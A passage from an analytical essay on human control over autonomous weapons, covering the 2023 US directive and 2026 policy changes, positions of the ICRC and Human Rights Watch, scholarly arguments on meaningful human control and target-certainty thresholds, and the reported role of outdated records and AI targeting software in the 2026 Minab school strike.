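- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, with the same restriction
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming

The second exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode. Like the ship's defences discussed earlier, a Patriot protects people from incoming fire, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a drone that searches for targets.

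Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways, and they must test it again after software changes. These requirements provide only some of the predictability that the argument for advance command depends on, because a test range will rarely include families sheltering under tarpaulins.

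Critics have focused on the exceptions, such as the deputy secretary of defense's power to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to these waivers and to the ambiguity of the key terms. The 2023 text also omits the 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets if they lose contact, though its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. For unsupervised weapons, it relies on limits set in advance and on a general principle that the department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. That principle does not cover the drone in the valley, because the drone behaved as its commander had intended at 2 a.m.

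### The 2026 memorandum and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

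The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

The memorandum offers little guidance on override. It calls for AI systems to respect the chain of command and for all of them to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that is out of contact for two hours fits this definition poorly, unless correcting it after it returns is enough. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. This probably rules out a refusal that a manufacturer controls remotely, but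 it does not clearly rule out a MinAI list that the government chose itself.

Congress may add its own requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill in June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would keep the standard of appropriate human judgement and write the directive's review process into law. It would also require the military to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep authority over lethal force with humans. The committee drew substantially on a bill by Kelly, though most of the committee's language follows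 a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

"Ultimate human responsibility" could fit the third position, since a commander who signs an advance directive accepts responsibility for what follows. But the draft's more specific requirements suggest a different reading. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. If a system has to offer these throughout an attack, the military could not use the drone in the valley. If it only has to offer them while a link exists, the draft would change much less. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve.

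The draft had not become law by early December. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its June draft and the bill the House of Representatives passed in July. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. The June wording shows what the committee wanted but may not be what Congress enacts.

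## The case for human judgement on each attack

Supporters of a fourth position think a person must make the legal and moral judgement on each attack, at or near the time it happens. The commander who sent a drone into the jammed valley decided at 2 a.m. what it could attack, and the drone applied his decision at 3.30, when the field had changed. Supporters of this position would object to that delay even if no families had moved into the field. They would let a machine-ethics component warn the person making the judgement, but not approve the attack in his place.

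In terms of the three signals, the weapon needs a fresh A for every attack:

final permission = A AND NOT V

G is missing because the component only advises. However, most arguments for this position are objections to machines that kill, and a machine that holds its fire kills nobody. A designer could accept those arguments and still make the component's refusal final:

final permission = A AND G AND NOT V

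Under this stricter rule, the weapon fires only if a person and the component both approve.

### The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch

These critics want what is usually called meaningful human control. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, when it argued that the law should require such control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute part of the phrase's success to "constructive ambiguity", since governments that disagree about what it requires can all endorse it.

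The ICRC and Human Rights Watch both want binding rules. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The two organisations support binding rules for different reasons.

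The ICRC's main ethical argument concerns intention. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) quotes the 2018 version and then criticizes it. According to the ICRC's argument, a soldier who fires at an armoured vehicle applies his intention to that attack, at a specific place and time, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon knows only that it will attack vehicles with a certain signature, somewhere in an area, during the next few minutes or hours. The ICRC added in 2021 that people sometimes decide not to use force even when it would be lawful, and that autonomous weapons remove this possibility of restraint. It also rejects the idea that control at the planning stage is enough. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini) reports its 2019 statement that human control "in the wider loop" does not adequately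 capture what IHL requires.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that a weapon without emotions could not read a person's intentions well enough to tell a fighter from a frightened civilian. It also argued that such weapons would lack compassion, which it later called "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians", and that nobody might be held responsible for crimes that resulted from their use. The first argument is a prediction about technology, so better machines could prove it wrong. Better software would not resolve the ICRC's objection, because the person who launched the weapon would still not have chosen the particular target.

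Their proposals have also differed. In 2021, the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour is unpredictable by design. Its proposal would allow others under strict limits, including human supervision and the power to intervene. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch long coordinated, has called for a ban on any autonomous weapon that does not allow meaningful human control, whatever its target. A drone that hunts radars could therefore be legal under the ICRC's proposal if someone supervised it. Under the campaign's, its legality would depend on how "meaningful" is defined. The gap has narrowed because the campaign now also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

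### Five levels of control

Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, try to turn the phrase into rules that a military could apply. Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with three things that a human must contribute:

- He must catch failures that the machine's own safeguards miss.
- He must be close enough to the decision for a court to hold him responsible if the attack is a crime.
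- He must ensure that a moral agent, and not an artefact, makes decisions about people's lives.

A person who judges each attack can prevent some disasters even if machines make fewer mistakes than people on average, because machines make some mistakes that almost any human would avoid. In adversarial tests, in which researchers try to fool a system, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

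They then adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what | What the weapon needs before it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A human decision |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | A human decision |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | Human approval |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises | No veto |
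| 5 | A program selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | Nothing further |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. A state could use a lower degree of human control only under an exception that states have agreed internationally, written as an if-then rule. The "if" part covers what the weapon attacks and whether it is defending or attacking, where it operates, and how it works. The "then" part gives the level. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest these starting points:

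- Level 3 may be enough when planners have already identified the target, because the person only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- Level 3 may also be enough for attacks on people where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas or in a desert. Somebody can then still check for wounded or surrendering soldiers.
- Level 4 may be acceptable for weapons that only defend, and only against objects.
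- An ability to loiter, learn or swarm makes a weapon less predictable, and is a reason to stay at levels 1 and 2.
- Level 5 is unacceptable unless the time and area are so narrow that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person.

The 2019 version was looser on defence, since it contemplated level 4 for any system that protects an occupied site or vehicle.

The last item leaves a little room for the third position, though Amoroso and Tamburrini use that room sparingly. They accept a salvo of missiles that divide up a line of tanks among themselves if the operator has already identified that line. They are more doubtful about the British Brimstone missile in the mode where it searches a marked box for targets. The missile can't loiter, so the operator must believe that targets are there, but nobody chooses which vehicle it hits. They call this a borderline case and would not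 exempt it. An earlier Brimstone that worked only in this mode was incompatible with Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person mark the target with a laser.

Levels 2 and 3 differ little. If the program suggests only one target, choosing it is much the same as approving it, and adding a second, obviously worse suggestion changes little. It matters more whether the person has enough information to disagree. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want the weapon to present its information in terms people understand and to explain its suggestions. They conceded in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly could not do this, and concluded that weapons without this ability were incompatible with meaningful human control. Taken literally, that conclusion could exclude many weapons in which a human approves every shot.

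### Missile defence and a hunt in a town

Suppose a battery like Israel's Iron Dome protects a town from rockets. It is defensive, attacks only objects and operates in a fairly simple environment, the sky above the town. The scheme therefore allows level 4, at which the battery launches interceptors by itself unless an operator vetoes them. No person has judged the individual interception, so a machine-ethics component may decide after all. The veto is not always much of a safeguard. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that some defensive responses may be too fast for a human to follow, and suggest using colours on the display to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. An operator might still be too late to stop a mistaken launch, though he could prevent the next one. The exception is reasonable mainly because nobody is aboard a rocket, and people in the town could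 die while the battery waited for approval.

In 2003, American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two crewed aircraft, one British and one American. A battery that can hit both rockets and crewed aircraft would need level 4 for rockets and a higher degree of human control for aircraft, and its software would have to tell them apart before applying either rule.

Suppose a small drone circles over a town full of civilians, looking for armed men. It is used for attack, it targets people, and it loiters among civilians while it searches, all of which are reasons for levels 1 and 2. The drone might show its operator three men with rifles on a roof and two men in an alley with a long tube. The component displays warnings that one man on the roof has not moved for several minutes and may be wounded, and that the tube could be a drainpipe. The operator can choose either group or neither, and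 if the link fails, the drone cannot attack. The ICRC's proposal would reach nearly the same result more directly by banning any autonomous weapon that targets people.

The drawback is that an enemy with a jammer can stop every attack. The force may then have to send soldiers into the town, and they may kill civilians too. The drone in the valley would also be illegal under the default, since the launchers moved at night and nobody chose the one it struck. If the commander had no other weapon that could reach the launchers, the rockets would keep falling on the town.

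### The freedom not to shoot

Many arguments for human judgement weaken as machines improve. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, offer one that is meant to hold even if machines improve. They assume that an autonomous weapon follows IHL at least as well as soldiers do, and ask what could still be wrong with using it.

The argument starts from the fact that international humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. A soldier who has established that he may shoot must still decide whether to do so. The main example comes from Walzer, who quotes George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not fire, partly because a man in that state is "visibly a fellow-creature". The man was still a lawful target, so a weapon that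 checked only whether a target was lawful would have shot him.

If a machine takes over this last step, the attacker can no longer refuse to kill, and the target can no longer hope that he will refuse. Shany and Shereshevsky connect both losses to human dignity, which in their view includes the belief that nobody's life is predetermined. They also fear that weapons that fire whenever the legal conditions are met could use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, whereas armies now are selective about when they use their permission to kill.

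Commanders could prevent much of that practical effect. Arkin's governor lets a weapon fire only when orders require an attack, and the order for the valley ruled out many lawful attacks. But commanders can't write orders in advance to spare someone like Orwell's runner, because no planner would think of a man holding up his trousers as he ran. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that engineers might one day build a weapon that imitates human restraint, and that this would weaken their case, but they see few signs that states plan to. Such a weapon would still be following a program when it spared someone.

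Earlier writers had appealed to compassion, and critics replied that soldiers also feel rage and fear. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this reply by valuing the choice itself, whether the soldier acts from pity, principle or whim. But they require less of the human than Amoroso and Tamburrini do. They require only that a person can intervene at some point during the engagement, so level 4 would be enough. They accept a formal power to choose, even if the person is under pressure or inclined to trust the machine. For the same reason, their objection doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, and a component that only warns would also be acceptable.

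The argument is weaker than its best example suggests. Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier partly because he could see the man holding up his trousers as he ran along the trench. A supervisor watching forty drones on a screen has the same formal power to refuse an attack, but is little more likely than the software to notice such a detail and spare the man.

Shany and Shereshevsky also do not claim that IHL clearly contains such a requirement. The Martens clause, an old treaty provision that appeals to "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies, might support one. But if lawyers may derive new duties from general principles, others may stretch the principle of military necessity just as far. They find human rights law more promising. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, stated that nobody should develop and put into operation autonomous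 weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. Even so, they would prefer states to write new rules.

They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss of choice. A state that wanted to use such a weapon would have to argue this, for example in its legal review.

### Heller's case against relying on the human

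Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, wrote before Shany and Shereshevsky, but several of his objections apply to their argument. He generally complains that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and Heller expects machines eventually to follow IHL better than these soldiers do. He thinks the law would then require states to use the machines.

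He first points out that older weapons also have the supposedly objectionable features. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can attack any submarine it finds within range. Soldiers aim barrage fire at an area rather than at particular people. People under a bomber at 25,000 feet are as faceless to its crew as they would be to a machine, and they can't tell whether a human or a program released the bomb. This seriously weakens both the claim that death by autonomous weapon is uniquely degrading and the ICRC's argument about intention.

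It weakens the argument from choice less. A bomber crew can turn back. Someone who launches a torpedo gives up that choice for minutes, while someone who launches a drone on a two-day search may give it up long before the eventual target walks into view. This is a difference of degree, but it can be very large.

Heller also doubts that mercy saves many people. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and pity for civilians does not stop an attacker who mistakes them for the enemy. He adds that about 90 per cent of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy. That figure is weak evidence of how often a soldier spares one particular, helpless man, but such cases are probably rare. Mercy can also endanger the soldiers who show it. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers chose to scare off a German who was enjoying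 the spring weather, and their sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends where the trenches were.

Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, human crews spare 5 lawful targets out of mercy but kill 30 civilians by mistake, while autonomous weapons spare nobody and kill 10 civilians. Using the autonomous weapons would therefore save 20 civilians but kill 5 more soldiers. To prefer the human crews, Shany and Shereshevsky would have to hold that the freedom to refrain justifies a net 15 extra deaths, or that this improvement is not "dramatic" enough to outweigh that freedom. They give no measure of "dramatic", so it is hard to say how large an improvement would defeat their argument.

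Heller wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before a battle, people choose a lawful class of targets and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as reliably as soldiers could. These people have time to think and are not under fire, whereas he expects people who supervise weapons in combat to approve too many attacks or to intervene wrongly. His proposal is close to the third position and has the same weakness, since the certifiers can't know what will change after the launch.

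His evidence of human error is a better reason to check people's attacks than to let weapons attack alone, because a component that can block a human's attack also catches some human mistakes. Under the stricter rule, A AND G AND NOT V, the component may refuse when a pilot mistakes a hospital for a barracks, and a soldier like Orwell can still decline to shoot a man holding up his trousers. But the force needs a working link, time for a person to look, and agreement between the person and the component, so this rule would prevent more lawful attacks than any of the others.

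Heller concedes that he can't refute the belief that it is simply wrong for a machine to kill a human, which he calls an article of faith. He finds more persuasive the objection that democracies may go to war more often if autonomous weapons spare their own soldiers and kill fewer foreign civilians. An ethics component would not prevent this, and it might make war more tempting by making the weapons more lawful.

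The argument from choice is therefore strongest for weapons that target people and act slowly enough for someone to look and decide. It has little force for missile defence, because there is normally nobody in the target to spare. The ICRC makes roughly the same distinction, between weapons that target people and those that target objects.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to start negotiations. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented an agreement. The United States preferred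 voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing international humanitarian law covers these weapons.

The conference instead gave a group of governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument, and campaigners called the outcome diluted.

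Many states support a treaty, but it is hard to say exactly how many. The figure in the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* dates from the middle of the conference. Jurist more cautiously describes the same 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

Under the experts' earlier guiding principles, from 2019, which Shany and Shereshevsky quote, interaction between humans and machines "may take various forms" and may occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, so long as it ensures compliance with the law. A careful mission order could satisfy this principle, which does not require anyone to be able to stop a weapon after launch.

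A new instrument that repeated this wording would let states adopt either the third or the fourth position. If it required a live veto throughout every attack, it would rule out the drone in the valley. If it required a person to approve each attack, it would also rule out automatic missile defence, unless states added exceptions like those of Amoroso and Tamburrini.

If a treaty adopted Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, a state that wanted more autonomy for its weapons would need the other states' consensus, and deadlock would leave the strict rule in place. At present, deadlock leaves each state to follow its own policy. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines. But a treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia have not joined the mine ban.

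## Whether the inputs to the ethics component can be trusted

An ethics component can apply a correct rule perfectly and still permit an unlawful attack if one of its inputs is false. A rule against bombing schools does not protect people in a school that the database lists as a barracks. This problem affects all four positions on override. If humans have the final decision, they still rely on the component for every attack they have no time to examine. If the component's refusal is final, it protects a hospital only when the component's data show that the hospital is there. If a commander sets limits in advance, the weapon needs sensors that can detect when it has reached a limit. If a person judges each attack and the component only advises, both may rely on the same false data.

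The component has four kinds of input, and each needs a different kind of check:

| Input | How it can be wrong | What validation means |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor classifications | The software takes a tractor for a tank | Calibration, or checking that the stated certainty matches how often the system is right |
| Intelligence and protected-site data | The map shows a barracks that is now a school | Freshness and provenance, or how old a record is and where it came from |
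| Mission rules | The code forbids less than the law does | Review of the translation from legal text to code |
| Human commands | An enemy forges a command or replays an old one | Authentication of the sender and of the order of messages |

### Certainty and the threshold

In Arkin's governor design, the perception system gives each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a measure of certainty, λ. Before the operation, planners set a certainty threshold, τ, for each class. The governor evaluates a possible attack only if the certainty about the target reaches the threshold. If the certainty is too low, the weapon could try to raise it, for example by flying lower to get a clearer view.

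The system's measure of certainty is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects it classifies as tanks with a certainty of 0.9 really are tanks. Testers can check this by comparing the classifications with the actual objects. But image classifiers can assign high certainty to objects unlike anything in their training data, so a system that is well calibrated in a desert may not be well calibrated in a snowy town.

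Once the certainty of a target's identification passes the threshold, the governor's logic discards the value. The blackboard records only that the system has identified the target, so certainties of 0.91 and 0.999 have the same effect on every later test. The published proportionality check does not account for the chance that the system has mistaken a bus for a tank.

Separate thresholds for each class are useful because some mistakes are worse than others. A designer could require a certainty of 0.99 before the system treats someone as a combatant, but only 0.1 before it treats a vehicle as an ambulance. With a single threshold of 0.9, the system would not treat a vehicle as an ambulance even if it was 60 per cent likely to be one.

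### How much doubt the law allows

The threshold for combatants has to fit the rule in Article 50 that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to places normally used for civilian purposes, such as schools and houses. Neither article gives a figure, but the rule can hardly mean any doubt at all, because attackers are almost never completely certain. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops.

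A threshold of 0.95 is therefore one interpretation of the rule, and other lawyers might choose a different number. The threshold also leaves out Article 57's duty to verify targets. If a man is 96 per cent likely to be a combatant, and one more pass overhead would confirm whether he is one at no risk, firing immediately would be hard to defend.

One way to choose the number is to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. If wrongly killing a civilian is *c* times as bad as wrongly sparing a combatant, firing does less expected harm than holding fire only when:

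certainty > c / (c + 1)

If *c* is 19, the threshold is 0.95, and if *c* is 99, it is 0.99. The law does not prescribe this calculation, but it shows that a planner who picks a threshold as low as 0.8 is treating a civilian's death as only four times as bad as letting a soldier go.

In civil wars and insurgencies, fighters often wear no uniform. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) expects doubt about who is a civilian to be common there, for soldiers and machines alike. He proposes treating people as civilians until they take a direct part in the fighting, which a machine could often judge from whether they are armed and where they are aiming. A weapon this cautious would spare many people it could lawfully attack, such as a lookout or a man calling in mortar fire on his phone, because their part in the fighting is hard to see.

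The design doesn't specify who should set the threshold. Changing one of the governor's law-of-war rules takes two-key permission, but planners set new thresholds for each mission. A commander could therefore remove much of civilians' protection without changing any rule, by lowering the threshold for "combatant" from 0.95 to 0.6. He also has a motive to do so, since a lower threshold produces more attacks. Engineers know the error rates better than he does, but they have no authority to decide how much risk civilians should bear.

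The state could sensibly set a minimum threshold during its legal review of the weapon and protect it with the same two keys as the law-of-war rules. The commander could then raise the threshold but not lower it. A state that shares the British view might add a second, lower minimum for cases where its troops are in danger. The target's value should not affect the threshold, because an enemy general's importance may justify more incidental harm but doesn't make the man on the screen more likely to be the general.

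### When half the alarms are false

How far to trust a sensor also depends on how rare the targets are. Suppose that one object in 20 in a search area is a military objective, and that the sensor flags 95 per cent of the objectives and, by mistake, 5 per cent of everything else. Among 8,000 objects, it would flag 380 of the 400 objectives and 380 of the 7,600 other objects, so only half of the flagged objects would be military objectives.

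Now suppose that the weapon attacks only if a second source of equal quality flags the same object:

| Second source | Objectives flagged by both | Other objects flagged by both | Share of joint flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 361 | 19 | 95% |
| Repeats the first half the time | 370.5 | 199.5 | 65% |
| Always repeats the first | 380 | 380 | 50% |

Using the independent source removes all but 19 of the 380 false alarms but also misses 19 more real objectives. A source that only repeats the first adds nothing, although an operator would see two sources agree. Even partial copying removes most of the benefit.

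Odds make the arithmetic easier to follow. The odds that an object is an objective start at 1 to 19. The sensor is 19 times as likely to flag an objective as anything else (95 per cent against 5), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 19:

- After one flag, the odds are even.
- After two, they are 19 to 1, or 95 per cent.
- After three, they are 361 to 1, or 99.7 per cent.

If the second source examines the object and does not flag it, the odds fall back to 1 to 19, where they were before the first flag.

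Truly independent sources are hard to get. Ten photographs of a lorry under a net, all taken by one camera, are closer to one source than to ten. An infrared camera fails for different reasons than an ordinary one, but an inflatable tank with a heater inside may fool both. Designers should test how often two sources make the *same* mistake, which cannot be calculated from their separate error rates.

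The example also shows why test results can mislead. On a range where half the objects are targets, a flag from the same sensor would be right 95 per cent of the time. In a town where one object in 200 is a target, it would be right about 9 per cent of the time. A certainty measure calibrated on the range would be badly overconfident in the town, even if the sensor worked just as well there.

### Target recognition in the field

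There is little public evidence on how well military systems recognise targets outside tests. The most specific figures are for Maven, American software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Image recognition has improved quickly since then, so Maven may do much better now.

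A single accuracy figure also combines two errors with very different consequences. If the weapon fails to notice a tank, the force loses a chance to attack, but if it mistakes a bus for a tank, it may kill everyone on board. The governor's designers would need a separate rate for each error, broken down by type of target and weather.

An enemy trying to hide makes the task even harder. A Ukrainian interviewee told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This mostly concerns missed targets, which would make a weapon less useful but not necessarily more dangerous to civilians.

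### Wood's reply to the critics

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, so using such weapons breaks the rule of distinction. Wood replies that the rule governs attacks rather than weapons. A bomb cannot distinguish between targets, but dropping one on a military objective is lawful if the attack meets the other rules. For an autonomous weapon, the commander must consider what it is likely to hit where it is used. Some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or vibration of heavy vehicles. One of these might be lawful on an empty plain but unlawful near a building site full of excavators.

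Wood also thinks that critics demand more of machines than the law demands of soldiers. Someone who wants to surrender must express this clearly, for instance by dropping his weapon and raising his hands, so soldiers don't have to guess his intent. Machines can learn to recognise such gestures. The wounded are harder to recognise, but the law protects a person who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and whether he should be depends on the information available to the attacker. For example, an infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man screaming, but a pilot overhead cannot.

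A state could abuse this reasoning by fitting poor sensors and then pleading that its weapon lacked the necessary information. Wood anticipates this objection and holds that a weapon's limitations do not excuse anyone, but instead determine where commanders may use it.

His most difficult example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. The attacking commander can bomb the building, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises combat dress very reliably, but is only moderately good at telling whether someone is holding a weapon. It would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it mistakes brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

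Wood rejects the intuition that it is worse to use a drone that singles out a cleaner than a bomb that kills her incidentally. On Wood's account, a drone is not an agent and cannot carry out an attack in the legal sense. The attacker is the commander, who aims at the command centre in both cases and expects fewer civilian deaths with the drone.

This is a good argument for choosing the drone over the bomb, but it does not show that the commander may use the drone as it stands. The drone finds the soldiers by their combat dress, so its weapon detector does little except cause it to kill cleaners by mistake. If he can switch the detector off, the duty to minimise civilian harm should require him to. An ethics component would not correct the mistake by itself, because the statement "this person is holding a rifle" would reach the blackboard as a fact.

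The argument also assumes that the commander knows the error rate. He can weigh three to five expected deaths against the value of the command centre, but not if that estimate came from tests in clear air and nobody knows how the drone performs in smoke. Wood's reply therefore refutes the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful in general, but it makes the lawfulness of each use depend on good test data.

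### Old records and missing ones

Accurate records of buildings and protected sites can later become false. Rebuilding the blackboard for each proposed attack does not help if it relies on an old record. Each record should therefore include the date it was last checked, its original source and the name of whoever verified it. The original source matters because two databases that copied the same report count as one source, as in the bottom row of the table above.

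Missing records are just as dangerous. If nobody has entered a school in the data, the blackboard contains no statement about it, so the prohibition that should protect the school stays false and does not block the attack. The governor cannot distinguish a site that analysts have checked from one that nobody has looked at.

A safer design would keep G false unless the component received a positive statement, such as "an analyst examined images of this building in the past seven days and found no sign of civilian use". The force would have to forgo some lawful attacks, and seven days may be too long for a building that refugees could enter overnight.

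### The school in Minab

The American strike on the Iranian school, mentioned earlier, shows how an outdated record can lead to an attack. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ.

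The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and a US official gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account. In May, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). President Trump told reporters in June, "I don't think it was us" (Associated Press, 2026). In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might be to blame.

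The missiles apparently hit the building that someone had selected. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the idea that the missiles struck the school by accident during an attack on the military site next door. This does not show that anyone knew the building was a school. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. News accounts differ on which crime, with Anzalone quoting a finding of an indiscriminate attack and EconoTimes quoting a finding of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission also examined a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, so its report may well contain both findings.

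Anonymous officials attribute the error mainly to old data. The military believed that the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Several things could have revealed the mistake:

- An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unnoticed, partly because military systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
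- Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images.
- Intelligence officers are supposed to check older target data against newer imagery, as Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains.
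- Databases carried warnings that information on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency".

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, that conclusion is hard to avoid, because someone had already identified the problem and a fixed building is not difficult to check.

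AI's role is less certain. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for the campaign. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. According to EconoTimes's summary of a later Bloomberg report, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it for attack.

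These accounts are compatible, since software can pass on a mistake that people made years earlier. Reports also differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside Maven. The Decoder states that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account establishes that Claude suggested the school.

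None of these reports describes image-recognition software that mistook the school for a base, or a weapon that selected the school by itself. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, much of the story still rests on anonymous sources.

No report of the strike mentions an ethics component, and a governor using the same records would probably have allowed it. The blackboard would have held a statement that the target was a military base and none that it was a school. If Maven relied on the same label, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, its recommendation would not have been independent confirmation. A rule against using expired records might have stopped the attack, provided that commanders in a hurry could not switch it off as easily as they reportedly bypassed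 the warnings.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI could help a great deal if it compares new images with old ones, as a person could have done in Minab, but it will repeat the errors in existing records if it checks only those.

### The Washington hearing

On 16 September 2026, the day before the UN findings became public, members of Congress held a hearing on military AI and human rights. The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research organisations. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, their main concern was that human approval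 may not be enough to ensure control as AI does more to identify and recommend targets and leaves people less time to intervene.

Authenticating a target in this sense means establishing that it is what the software reports. A person's approval does not authenticate the target if that person has only the software's summary. Trusting such advice too readily is a separate problem, because even a sceptical officer needs fresh images or another source to discover a mistake.

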